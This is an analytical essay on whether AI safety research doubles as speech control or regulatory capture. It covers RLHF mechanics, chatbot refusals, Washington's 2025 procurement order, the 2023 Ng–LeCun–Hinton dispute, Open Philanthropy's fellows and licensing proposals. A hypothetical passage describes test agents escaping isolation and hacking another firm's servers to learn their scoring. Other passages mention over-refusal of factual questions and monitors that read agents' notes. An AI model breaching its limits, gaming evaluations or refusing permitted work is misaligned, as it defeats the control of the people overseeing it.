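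Jacobs's second objection is that Andreessen never addresses whether AI will harm society, the question that heads that part of his essay. Andreessen discusses only who would get to define harm. Jacobs finds this inconsistent, because the essay opens by promising AI tutors and assistants of infinite compassion and helpfulness. If Andreessen finds "help" perfectly clear, Jacobs argues, he cannot treat "harm" as hopelessly vague. This is a fair objection, though someone might agree on what helps a pupil learn fractions and still distrust a committee's judgment about misinformation.

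Jacobs answers the slippery slope argument with a Latin maxim, *abusus non tollit usum*, which means that the abuse of a thing is no argument against its proper use. If it were, he says, there could be no laws at all. The maxim rebuts the idea that a rule is bad merely because someone might misuse it. But Andreessen had made the stronger claim that misuse is inevitable, which is a prediction about governments that a maxim cannot refute.

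Elsewhere in the notes, Jacobs doubts that people control AI as fully as Andreessen says. He points out that chatbots invented court decisions and insisted they were real, though nobody designed them to do so. Jacobs worries about control even though he does not believe AI will cause human extinction, and his worry has nothing to do with hate speech.

### One method, two purposes

The reply is weakest when it moves from aims to methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which alignment researchers helped invent, made ChatGPT follow instructions but also made it refuse some of them. In 2017 a group from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, used an early version to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy for people to recognise but hard to specify in code.

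For a chatbot, the process begins with a model that developers have trained to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. This model can continue a recipe, a legal brief or a racist rant, and has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. The developers usually train it next on thousands of good answers written by people, so that it learns the form of a helpful reply. Then they have it produce two or more answers to the same request, and human raters choose the best one by following written guidelines.

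People cannot rate every answer a chatbot will give, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where *a* and *b* are their scores. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that the rater picks A is about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the raters' actual choices as closely as possible. In the last stage, the chatbot produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting version.

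The mathematics is the same whatever the raters prefer. If a user asks for a summary of a letter and the raters choose the short, accurate answer, the chatbot learns to follow the user's intention. If a user asks for a joke about an ethnic group and the guidelines tell raters to prefer a polite refusal, the chatbot learns to refuse. A company with different guidelines could use the same software to produce a chatbot that tells the joke, praises the government or never mentions a competitor.

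The two lessons also interfere with each other. The chatbot learns the guidelines as a general tendency from many examples, not as a list of rules, and the tendency can spread to requests that nobody meant to forbid. An early version of ChatGPT treated the question of whether men are taller than women on average as dangerous, and gave an inoffensive answer instead of the true one. Critics saw political bias in such behaviour. It was also an alignment failure by the narrower definition, since OpenAI presumably did not want its product to answer factual questions incorrectly.

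Soon after ChatGPT's release, Christiano warned that if companies used alignment techniques to produce "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems", people who were annoyed by those systems might turn against alignment itself. Andreessen did so six months later. Stephen Casper, in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near-term*, did not dispute the warning but objected to the idea that work on existential safety is separate from work on present systems. There is good reason to side with Casper about the research, because today's chatbots are the systems available for testing, and a developer who cannot get one to follow a simple rule reliably has little ground for confidence about a stronger one.

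Christiano's distinction still holds for decisions about what a model should say. A method for making a model do what its developer wants does not determine whether the model should write erotica or comment on elections, and two companies can choose differently. This is somewhat reassuring if there are many companies. But if only three or four can afford to build the strongest models, and they share an outlook or a regulator, the same method gives a few people a great deal of influence over the output of everyone else's software. Safety researchers cannot dismiss this concern by saying they invented the method for another purpose.

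### A joke, a pathogen and a break-in

How well the reply holds depends on the case. The first case, a chatbot refusing a user's request for an offensive joke, is content moderation by any definition. In June 2023 OpenAI blocked requests for hateful, violent or adult material, as Gordon reported. Companies had a plain commercial motive for such rules after Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay because it made racist remarks. Elon Musk was already complaining about "training A.I. to be woke" and talking about a rival called TruthGPT. Gordon also noted that Andreessen's essay gave no specific example of AI censorship going too far, though it would not have been hard to find one.

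The joke would not kill anyone, so fear of extinction is no reason to forbid a chatbot from telling it. An alignment researcher might still study the refusal to test whether the model follows its developer's rule when users try to persuade it not to. But the researcher could learn just as much from a model whose developer had ordered it to tell every joke on request, so Andreessen could have abolished the rule without affecting the research.

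A request for help in making a pathogen more contagious is a harder case for the safety side. When the model refuses, it withholds content that the user asked for and that its developer decided in advance to restrict. The purpose is to prevent mass death, so this is work on catastrophic risk, but it is also a restriction on what a model may say. The danger here is not loss of control, since a model that gave full instructions would be obeying its user. This case therefore contradicts the claim that work on catastrophic risk never concerns the content of speech.

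Unlike with the joke, the developer refuses because of what a reader could do with the answer, not because of the opinion in it, and a person of any political party could build the weapon. Andreessen accepts that AI will help terrorists and hostile governments, includes bioweapons among the crimes he has in mind, and wants society to prevent such crimes where it can. He would rely on existing law and on AI for biological defence. Both are compatible with a model that refuses to give the instructions, and prosecuting someone after an epidemic would be a poor substitute for that refusal.

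Refusals will sometimes block people with honest reasons to ask, such as a vaccine researcher who may need the same facts as a poisoner. Someone has to decide where general biology ends and practical assistance begins, and that person could forbid too much out of caution or let the forbidden category grow over time. Andreessen's account of how content rules grow has some force here. It is a reason to keep the category narrow, publish it and let outsiders check what the model refuses, but not to abandon it.

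The third case is hypothetical and contains no forbidden statement. A company is testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are models that carry out computer tasks by themselves. The company intends to keep the agents isolated from the outside world and from one another, but the agents find a way to exchange messages, and some break into another firm's servers to learn how the test will score them.

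A moderator could read those messages for slurs, erotica and misinformation and find nothing to remove. The failure is that the agents went where they had no permission to go. Public debate about left-wing chatbots has no bearing on that, and a company with no speech rules would have the same problem. Such a break-in would fall far short of a catastrophe, and because the company had set the agents to practise hacking, it would not show that an AI will act against its owners unprompted. But alignment researchers worry about this kind of failure. Andreessen told Thompson he would reconsider if AI did devious things on its own initiative, and the break-in would come fairly close to that.

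Work on catastrophic risk and content moderation can use similar tools. One way to catch AI agents that might exceed their authority is to have another program read everything they write and flag signs of such a plan early. A company could build a hate speech filter in much the same way, though it would search people's conversations for hate speech rather than a machine's working notes for signs of a plan.

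### Washington sets conditions on output

Andreessen predicted a slippery slope in which pressure from agencies and activists would turn safety measures into tools for controlling speech. By late 2026 the American government had set conditions on what AI models say, but the officials who set them were critics of AI safety.

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows federal agencies to buy large language models only if they meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires accuracy, historical truthfulness and acknowledgement of uncertainty where evidence is incomplete. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers to skew answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Contracts must include these terms, and a supplier that loses a contract for breaking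 them may have to pay for removing its model. In a speech at a Paris summit five months earlier, Vice-President JD Vance had said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future and had promised to keep American AI free of ideological bias.

Supporters of the order can reasonably deny that it is censorship. A government may specify what it buys, as it does with lorries and software, and the order leaves companies free to sell any model to other customers. It also states that government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. A developer can satisfy part of the neutrality principle by disclosing its instructions to the model. On this view, the order only stops companies from slipping their own politics into a tool that civil servants use.

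But "neutral" raises the same question that Andreessen asked about "aligned", because someone has to decide which answers are ideological. The order already names one dogma, from one side of American politics, and a later administration could keep the procurement rule and replace the example. The rule may also affect models used outside the government, since training a separate model for one customer is expensive and a company with large government contracts has a reason to make its main product acceptable to the government.

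This supports the part of the slope claim that says governments want a say in AI output and will use what leverage they have, but it counts against the part that says safety work provides the leverage. The White House used the government's power as a customer, which would exist even if nobody had ever worried about extinction. It used no licensing agency, test for dangerous capabilities or alignment researcher to write the order. In Britain, the official testing institute moved away from speech when the government renamed it in February 2025, saying that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

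One order cannot refute a prediction about what safety agencies might do later, and a licensing office would give a government more control than a purchasing contract, because the office could keep a model from every customer at once. The law creating such an office would have to limit it to judging dangerous capabilities, and courts would have to enforce that limit. Andreessen's proposal to have no such office would remove that route to control over speech, but the government could still use its purchasing contracts and companies could still use the guidelines they give raters.

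## Were the researchers speaking for the AI companies?

Andreessen, who called paid researchers bootleggers, was an investor. In late October 2023 two leading AI scientists, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, made a related accusation, and this time prominent researchers answered. Ng had co-founded Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and later became chief scientist of the AI group at Baidu, the Chinese search company. LeCun, who worked at Meta, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton and Bengio now feared that AI could cause human extinction.

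### The last week of October

Ng's criticism was mild at first. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, published in his newsletter The Batch on 25 October, he wrote that he had sought out people who feared extinction and found their arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He did not doubt that many were sincere, but he thought others stood to gain money from fear, individuals through speaking fees, non-profits through fundraising and legislators through campaign donations. Separately, he wrote that AI companies' lobbyists were telling governments that large AI models were dangerous enough to need licences, and that some of these companies would rather not compete with open source.

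A few days later, Ng went further in an interview with the *Australian Financial Review*, saying that large technology companies that disliked competing with open source were themselves "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". According to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023), he called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea" but said he favoured "thoughtful regulation".

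LeCun's accusation came out of a quarrel with Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had organised the March letter calling for a pause. On 29 October Tegmark asked LeCun on X for "arguments rather than acronyms". He thanked the British prime minister and the president of the European Commission for seeing that the case for existential risk "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone". He attributed that case to Alan Turing, Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell, Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

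In posts reproduced by DailyAI, LeCun replied that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying" and attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He told Tegmark that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research. If they succeeded, LeCun warned, a few companies would control AI and with it "people's entire digital diet". He wanted AI platforms to be open source because only then could they "reflect the entirety of human knowledge and culture", as Tangermann quotes him in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*.

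On Tuesday 31 October, Hinton replied to Ng that one fact did not fit the theory of a big-tech conspiracy: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat." Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reported that LeCun told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models. Hinton sarcastically suggested open-sourcing nuclear weapons too. The next day, as the British summit opened, LeCun said he did not object to regulating products, such as driving assistance, but opposed regulating research and development, particularly through "arbitrary limits on computation levels".

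### What Hinton's departure proves

Hinton's departure from Google is good evidence against the idea that large companies invented the fear of extinction. Leaving may not have been much of a sacrifice, since VentureBeat mentions a party for his retirement. But he thought he could speak more freely outside the company, which would be odd if Google had wanted its scientists to spread that fear.

Ng had not quite said what Hinton attributed to him. Six days earlier, Ng had written that many worried people were sincere. Even his harsher remark was about companies spreading fear, which they could do even if the fear began elsewhere. Hinton refuted the strongest version of the charge but left open the possibility that some firms were exploiting an honest belief.

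Hinton's departure from Google is an even weaker answer to LeCun, who had already conceded that Hinton was honest by using the word "inadvertently". LeCun's complaint is another version of the Baptists and bootleggers theory, with Hinton as a Baptist. By that reasoning, leaving Google only made Hinton more useful to the lobbyists.

LeCun was not entirely consistent about whether the executives were lying. He boasted that at least one big technology company, meaning Meta, was "not lying about AI existential risk", and then said that lying was "a big word that I haven't used". He added that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried" but had a "superiority complex" that led them to think they could be trusted with AI and the public could not. This makes his charge harder to answer, because even proof that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei believed everything they said about the risk would not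 refute it.

Hinton and Bengio have a better defence in a proposal they had just made. According to VentureBeat, they and 22 other academics and experts called on companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. An AI company would have been unlikely to want its spokesmen to demand that. The required spending would also rise with the research budget, unlike the fixed costs that critics of licensing feared. This is only one proposal, though, and the same scientists could have supported others that favoured incumbents.

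Tegmark weakened his own reply by citing three chief executives alongside Turing, Russell and Bengio. Turing died in 1954 and had no commercial interest in the debate, and Russell and Bengio were university professors. But the executives were easy to criticize, and LeCun criticized them. Tegmark's complaint about corporate lobbying had some force against LeCun, a Meta employee, but it didn't address whether the other companies were lobbying too.

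Hassabis answered in a CNBC interview on the same Tuesday as Hinton. He denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture and said he disagreed with "most of those comments from Yann", according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. He listed three kinds of risk: near-term harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse by bad actors, and the long-term difficulty of controlling very capable systems. He wanted to discuss regulating such systems well before they arrived.

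Hassabis's denial is weak evidence because he was the one accused, and DeepMind was then advising the British government on its approach to AI. But he also described misuse as partly a question of "proliferation of these systems and access to these systems". That view gives someone a reason to restrict the release of powerful open models, whatever the effect on their company's profits. LeCun could have accepted that Hassabis believed this and still objected to the restrictions.

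### Why the movement kept close to the companies

By 2022, people in AI safety were asking each other why they didn't treat AI companies the way environmental campaigners treat oil companies. Two of the largest safety teams worked inside DeepMind and OpenAI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and worried about its dangers early on. OpenAI's founders presented their company as a safeguard against harmful AI. Some of its safety researchers then left to found Anthropic, which raised $580 million, mostly from people in or close to the effective altruism movement.

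Some of the founders started their companies because they were already afraid of AI, which complicates the idea that the companies hired people to be afraid. They thought a race among many laboratories would leave little room for safety, and hoped that a careful laboratory with a clear lead could take its time. But a person who joins a company out of fear still gains a salary, shares and colleagues there, which make it harder to conclude that the company is making matters worse.

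The usual arguments for staying friendly with the AI companies were practical. Public shaming would do most harm to the companies that responded to it, and the lead would pass to firms that cared less about the danger, such as Facebook, or to China. The laboratories gave their safety teams money and access to the newest models. The safety field also needed to recruit from the wider group of AI researchers, who might turn hostile if safety advocates tried to stop their work. All of these arguments depended on the friendly laboratories being more careful when it mattered.

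Some people in the movement considered an alliance much like the one Andreessen later alleged. They observed that large drug companies get along well with their regulator because they can afford lawyers and paperwork that would ruin a small competitor. Rules that let only three big companies pursue human-level AI, slowly and carefully, might therefore please both alignment researchers and those companies. One supporter with libertarian sympathies, who himself called this regulatory capture, hated the idea but was ready to accept it if nothing else would work.

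That is about as damaging an admission as the safety side made, and it came before ChatGPT. But the idea was one of several, along with limits on training data, technical standards and an agreement with China. When asked for the movement's plan, people working on AI policy tended to say that somebody else had it. Since the movement had no plan, it was not carrying out a plot for the companies, though it might well have accepted a company's help.

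### The fellows in Congress

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* gave the most detailed account of the money. Published on 13 October 2023, two weeks before the scientists' quarrel, it reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It paid the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had in effect created in 2022 with a grant of nearly $3 million.

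Horizon fellows worked on AI or biosecurity for three senators who were leading Chuck Schumer's effort on AI legislation. Another fellow came directly from a job at OpenAI to work for Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing AI developers. American law allows non-profits to pay congressional fellows' salaries, but Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to AI companies.

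Those ties were close. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. One of Anthropic's four directors, Luke Muehlhauser, ran the foundation's work on AI policy. Holden Karnofsky, its former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with her brother Dario. The foundation had also given $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence statement on extinction. That spring it gave more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation, a think tank whose head helped oversee Anthropic as a trustee.

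Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work, not an investment, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic shares back into philanthropy. That removes most of his private motive, but the foundation would still have more money for its work if Anthropic did well. Horizon said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risk. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but had also said that the programme valued ideological diversity.

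These facts show that a small group had money, access to legislators and a shared view of the danger, but not that AI companies were directing it. Most of the payments Politico described went from a foundation to companies, researchers and staffers. If companies had been buying advocates, the money would have come from the companies. The clearest examples of company payments are the ordinary salaries of safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind.

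Another complaint was that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", as Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. "Covertly" is too strong for the fellowships, since Horizon listed fellows and their placements on its website. It better describes the conduct of Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist. Alstott said he sent a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staffers, and he asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he made this request because the document was unfinished.

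The critics quoted in Politico made two accusations that are hard to reconcile, since one implies that AI companies gain from a strict law and the other that they gain from delay. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply with it. She and others also feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and copyright, which might suit companies that wanted no rules on those subjects. According to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, lobbyists themselves counted the lack of any legislation as a success, which fits the second accusation better.

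The companies also helped fund staff in some of the same offices through a separate scheme. In December, Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supplied about 35 per cent of the money for six new AI fellows in the Senate. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised both Microsoft and OpenAI, had proposed the scheme to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which ran it. Two of the senators with Horizon fellows also took fellows from this scheme. OpenAI evidently did not need to use a charity to conceal its funding of congressional staff, though the two networks were not wholly separate, since Horizon gave the new scheme $150,000.

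Horizon's later record looks less like a service to the industry. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine of its fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. At least one had worked to support export controls on advanced chips to China, a policy that costs Nvidia sales. But those controls also hold back Chinese competitors of the American laboratories, so even this example does not settle whose interests the network served.

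### The price of access

Any benefit the companies got from their closeness to safety researchers may have been fewer public campaigns for a pause in AI development. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, one commenter thought the movement ought to discuss its funders' "inside-companies strategy". The commenter cited Holly Elmore, a pause campaigner, who had written that many of the movement's institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause because doing so might jeopardise their influence.

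A researcher who keeps quiet about stopping an employer's work would be captured in a different way from the one LeCun and Ng described. Andreessen alleged that researchers exaggerated the danger to please their employers, but this researcher would be erring in the opposite direction, by asking for too little. The 2022 arguments for staying friendly with the laboratories make this second failure more plausible, since they were reasons to avoid measures that the laboratories would hate. Hinton left Google because he wanted to say more, and researchers who stayed at their companies may sometimes have wanted to as well.

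### The executives who were not afraid

Ng blamed "large tech companies", and Business Insider's headline described his charge as one against Big Tech. But the leaders of the largest technology companies mostly played down fears of AI. Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea "overhyped" in 2018. In June 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. That November Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who has probably gained more from the AI boom than anyone, told the *New Yorker* that AI was no different from how microwaves work.

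Some technology executives were exceptions. Elon Musk had warned of extinction for years, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the statement in May 2023. Sundar Pichai of Google told an interviewer that year that people might lose control of the technology. Smaller AI companies were divided as well. Aidan Gomez, who ran the start-up Cohere, told reporters before the British summit that existential risk was a distraction from misinformation and other present harms.

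The pattern is hard to explain if fear of extinction was good for big technology companies in general. Zuckerberg seems to have thought it was bad for Facebook. The journalist Cade Metz reports that in 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting with Facebook researchers, including LeCun, to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI.

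The record does not clear the three men LeCun named, however, because they were the laboratory leaders who did talk about extinction. Altman had done so since at least February 2015, most of a year before OpenAI was founded, when he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He is unlikely to have written this as part of a plan to capture a regulator eight years later. But in November 2023 he told an interviewer that he did not think everyone would go extinct. He may have changed his mind, or he may have found that fear helped a young laboratory attract money and engineers but was less useful to a large company facing new laws. His public statements do not show which explanation is right.

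### The accusers' interests

LeCun worked for a company that gave away its main language models and would have been hurt by restrictions on open release. Ng's interest was less obvious. In his October letter he complained that talk of extinction was putting high-school students off AI. His examples were students taking courses designed by Kira Learning, a company his investment firm, AI Fund, had invested in, and he disclosed the connection. AI Fund also published the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023), in which he called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped". By his own account of incentives, someone who invests in AI companies and teaches people to build AI has a reason to call those fears overhyped.

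Andreessen, whose interest Jacobs had already pointed out, had more at stake than either of them. The light rules he recommended would have suited his start-up investments and Meta, where he was a director.

As he prepared to leave Meta in late 2025, LeCun dismissed the whole concept of general intelligence, and Hassabis told him he was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun's scepticism about AI's grander prospects had not softened, which suggests that Meta was not its source. If leaving Google counts in favour of Hinton's sincerity, this counts a little in favour of LeCun's.

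### When an interest matters

A speaker's interests matter most when people have to take his word. If the head of a laboratory says he has seen alarming results and the government should trust him, his word is most of the evidence, so people should ask what he stands to gain. If he argues that a machine with almost any goal will do better when nobody switches it off, people can examine the argument themselves, and its quality doesn't depend on whether Hinton or a lobbyist makes it.

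Probability gives a way to work out how much to discount a warning. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is serious, which is odds of 1 to 9. She believes that a chief executive hoping for a licence would warn of it nine times in ten whether it was real or not. His warning is no evidence either way, so she should stay at 10 per cent. She thinks a retired scientist would be three times as likely to warn her if the danger were real. His warning multiplies the odds by three, to 3 to 9, so she should move to 25 per cent. The figures are invented, but the executive's interest gives her a reason only to disregard his warning, not to think the danger smaller than she did before he spoke.

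On the other side of the debate, Ng's investments through AI Fund are a reason for caution when he reports in his letter that students are frightened, because the public has only his word for it. But they don't affect whether he is right that people who predict extinction cannot say how it would happen. Alignment researchers have to answer that complaint with a specific account of how control could fail.

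Most people cannot judge the technical arguments and have to rely on experts, so the experts' interests matter. It is sensible to give more weight to people who would lose by what they say, or who said it before they had anything to gain. Hinton and Bengio meet that standard fairly well, and Altman's 2015 statement meets it better than anything he said while asking the Senate to require licences. But motives don't settle LeCun's charge of unwitting help, which depends on whether the worried scientists supported the rules that the large companies wanted.

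## Did safety researchers support or oppose licensing?

Yoshua Bengio asked the US Senate for AI licences in July 2023, three months before LeCun told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were inadvertently helping the large companies. Bengio's request makes it harder to answer the capture claim by saying that many safety researchers opposed licensing. Some did, but the best-known proposals from the safety side that year called for licences or a halt to large training runs, and the most detailed criticism of licensing came from people outside the catastrophic-risk camp.

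### From trigger to revocation

*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford University policy brief, compared licensing with three milder rules that politicians were also discussing. Disclosure requires a developer to publish information about its system, registration requires it to give information to the government, and auditing requires someone to check the system against a standard. Licensing requires the developer to apply for approval and wait for it.

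In August 2023 Thomas Larsen, a former technical safety researcher, announced a new advocacy group in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* (Larsen, 2023). The group's draft law contained several triggers for requiring a model to be licensed. One was a score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Larsen said the group had set the threshold just above 68.9 per cent, the score of Meta's open model Llama 2. He saw little point in restricting weaker models when anyone could use Llama 2 instead, and he thought someone might plausibly turn a stronger model into something dangerous.

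On LessWrong, a reader of the Center for AI Policy's announcement replied that dozens of modified versions of Llama 2 already scored above 70 per cent and were "laughably far from threats". The reader also disliked a trigger based on parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, because many academic models with more than 80 billion parameters were much weaker than the 70-billion version of Llama. The reader thought training cost was a better measure, but someone else pointed out that costs fall every year as chips and algorithms improve. Guha and colleagues noted that a developer could also evade a trigger by building several models just below the limit and combining their outputs.

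A developer would apply for a licence once its planned model met the trigger. Gregory Smith (2024), a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, illustrated this with Microsoft and OpenAI in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) suggested conditions for the training licence, including protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before training begins.

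Models can leak before any public release, which is a reason to require permission for training even though an unreleased model has no customers to harm yet. Meta announced its first LLaMA model in February 2023 and let researchers apply for access, and within a week users had posted it on several websites.

The regulator then has to evaluate the model, or have outsiders do it. Anderljung and colleagues wanted the tests to find out what dangerous things a model can do, such as designing a biochemical weapon, and how reliably it does what its user or developer intends. They would count an ability as dangerous only if the model significantly increased the risk beyond what people could do without it. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, the regulator will license the model anyway. Smith admitted that the science of evaluating AI was still at an early stage and that leading developers kept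 discovering new abilities after release.

A licence to release a model might require the company to watch for dangerous use and report what it finds. Developers update their models often, so the licensing agency has to decide which updates need a new application. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha et al., 2024), the full article behind the Stanford brief, looks at how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles such updates. By August 2024 the FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, and it was exploring plans under which the first approval would cover limited later changes.

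A licensing agency can revoke a developer's licence if the developer breaks its conditions. A company that runs a model on its own servers can then switch it off, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A cautious agency would therefore have good reason to refuse open releases from the start. Supporters of open source had grounds to think that licensing would hurt them most, even if its proponents meant to treat everyone alike.

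### What people asked for in 2023

Anderljung and colleagues gave licensing hedged support in *Frontier AI Regulation*, the most detailed proposal of that summer. OpenAI (2023) published the paper on its website on 6 July, which seems to weaken any claim that safety researchers kept their distance from the companies on licensing. But Anderljung and colleagues thought only the highest-risk AI activities warranted licences, and that licensing the systems of the day could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, was just as tentative in its summary, writing that the right regime "may even include licensing requirements".

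They also saw the problem Andreessen had described a month earlier. They wrote that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator has enough expertise, and that the people designing regulation should actively combat this. They suggested subsidies for smaller developers and waiting periods before former regulators could work for the firms they had regulated. These measures might not have worked, but people who wanted only to protect OpenAI would have had little reason to propose them.

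Others were less cautious. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND and a trustee of Anthropic, told the Senate "we need a licensing regime" (quoted in *Certified Safe*, 2024, a later design for such a regime). He also wanted the government to be able to stop developers from freely sharing the most capable models. Bengio, in his testimony on 25 July, asked for national and international rules, including licences for people and organisations, independent audits, and restrictions on systems with unacceptable risks.

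Bengio, Hinton and 22 others called for licensing in the October document in which they also demanded more spending on safety. Guha and colleagues cited it as an example of researchers asking for licensing, as Altman had.

The Center for AI Policy went further than any of them. Its bill would have combined licences with hardware monitoring and strict liability, under which developers pay for severe harm even if they were not careless. It would also have created a federal authority with emergency powers to shut down frontier development. The group thought governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years. It described its aim as a "stop button for AI", and licensing was partly a way to prepare for such a stop.

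Other safety advocates, including the signatories of the March 2023 letter, asked for an immediate halt. Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In *Time* that month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries.

In September the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether to campaign for a pause. The organiser's announcement, *Debate series*, said that the March letter was unlikely to succeed but had drawn substantial attention to slowing AI down. Rob Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, agreed that the world needed to pause large training runs and wanted the pause set by agreement among countries and international companies. Nora Belrose (2023), who led research on the inner workings of models at the non-profit EleutherAI, argued against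 a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*.

Mowshowitz fits neither group easily. He did not ask for licences in the bargain he offered in June, and on EconTalk he complained about the spread of licences in general, not about licences for AI.

| Who | What they asked for in 2023 | Whom it would bind | Was it a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the March letter | A pause of at least six months on training systems stronger than GPT-4 | Every laboratory able to train such a system | No, a temporary halt |
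| Yudkowsky | An indefinite worldwide stop to large training runs | Everyone, including governments and armed forces | No, a ban |
| Matheny | Licences, and limits on sharing the most capable models | Developers above a certain size and capability of model | Yes |
| Mowshowitz | Far more spending on safety, and quiet work with companies and officials | Companies that agreed to it | No |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Safety standards and reporting, with licences if the risks became severe enough | Developers of frontier models | Yes, conditionally |
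| Bengio | Licences, audits and restrictions on unacceptably risky systems | People and organisations developing powerful AI | Yes |
| Center for AI Policy | Licences, hardware monitoring, strict liability and emergency powers | At first mainly OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and people working with their models | Yes |
| Belrose | No pause | Nobody | No, but she was arguing against a pause |
| Bensinger | A pause on large training runs by international agreement | Countries and international companies | No, a halt |
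| Hinton, Bengio and 22 others | A third of AI research budgets for safety, and licensing | Companies and governments | Yes, among other measures |

Five of the ten entries include licensing, although Bengio contributed to two of those five. Three call for a halt, and none of the ten argues against licensing as such.

### Three reasons to object

Some people in the safety community feared concentrated power more than a lack of rules. Belrose doubted that anyone could establish a global pause that achieved its supporters' goals. Even if someone could, she thought the global institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny, which she considered an existential risk. Her argument is against policing computers worldwide, and it applies only weakly to a licensing office in one country. A critic in the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* described Belrose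 as a supporter of stronger international regulation, so that essay alone is not enough to count her as an opponent of licences.

Matthew Barnett worried that a temporary rule might never end. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he recalled that Germany suspended nuclear power for three months after the 2011 Fukushima accident and eventually phased it out. He thought restrictive regulation could also lead to an indefinite pause, even if no government declared one. Andreessen had made a similar prediction about speech rules, but Barnett's example fits AI better because it concerns a government's response to a technological danger.

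Distrust of government was common on LessWrong. In a comment on the Center for AI Policy's announcement, a regular called Raemon summarised the critics' fear that the group would create a "huge opaque bureaucracy with lots of power, no understanding", which industry would then capture. He thought such objections were basically right but suspected they were not the critics' main reason for opposing the group, because most of the critics did not think AI was likely to cause a catastrophe. He would have hated to see such powerful controls on most new technologies but accepted them for anything comparable to nuclear or biological weapons.

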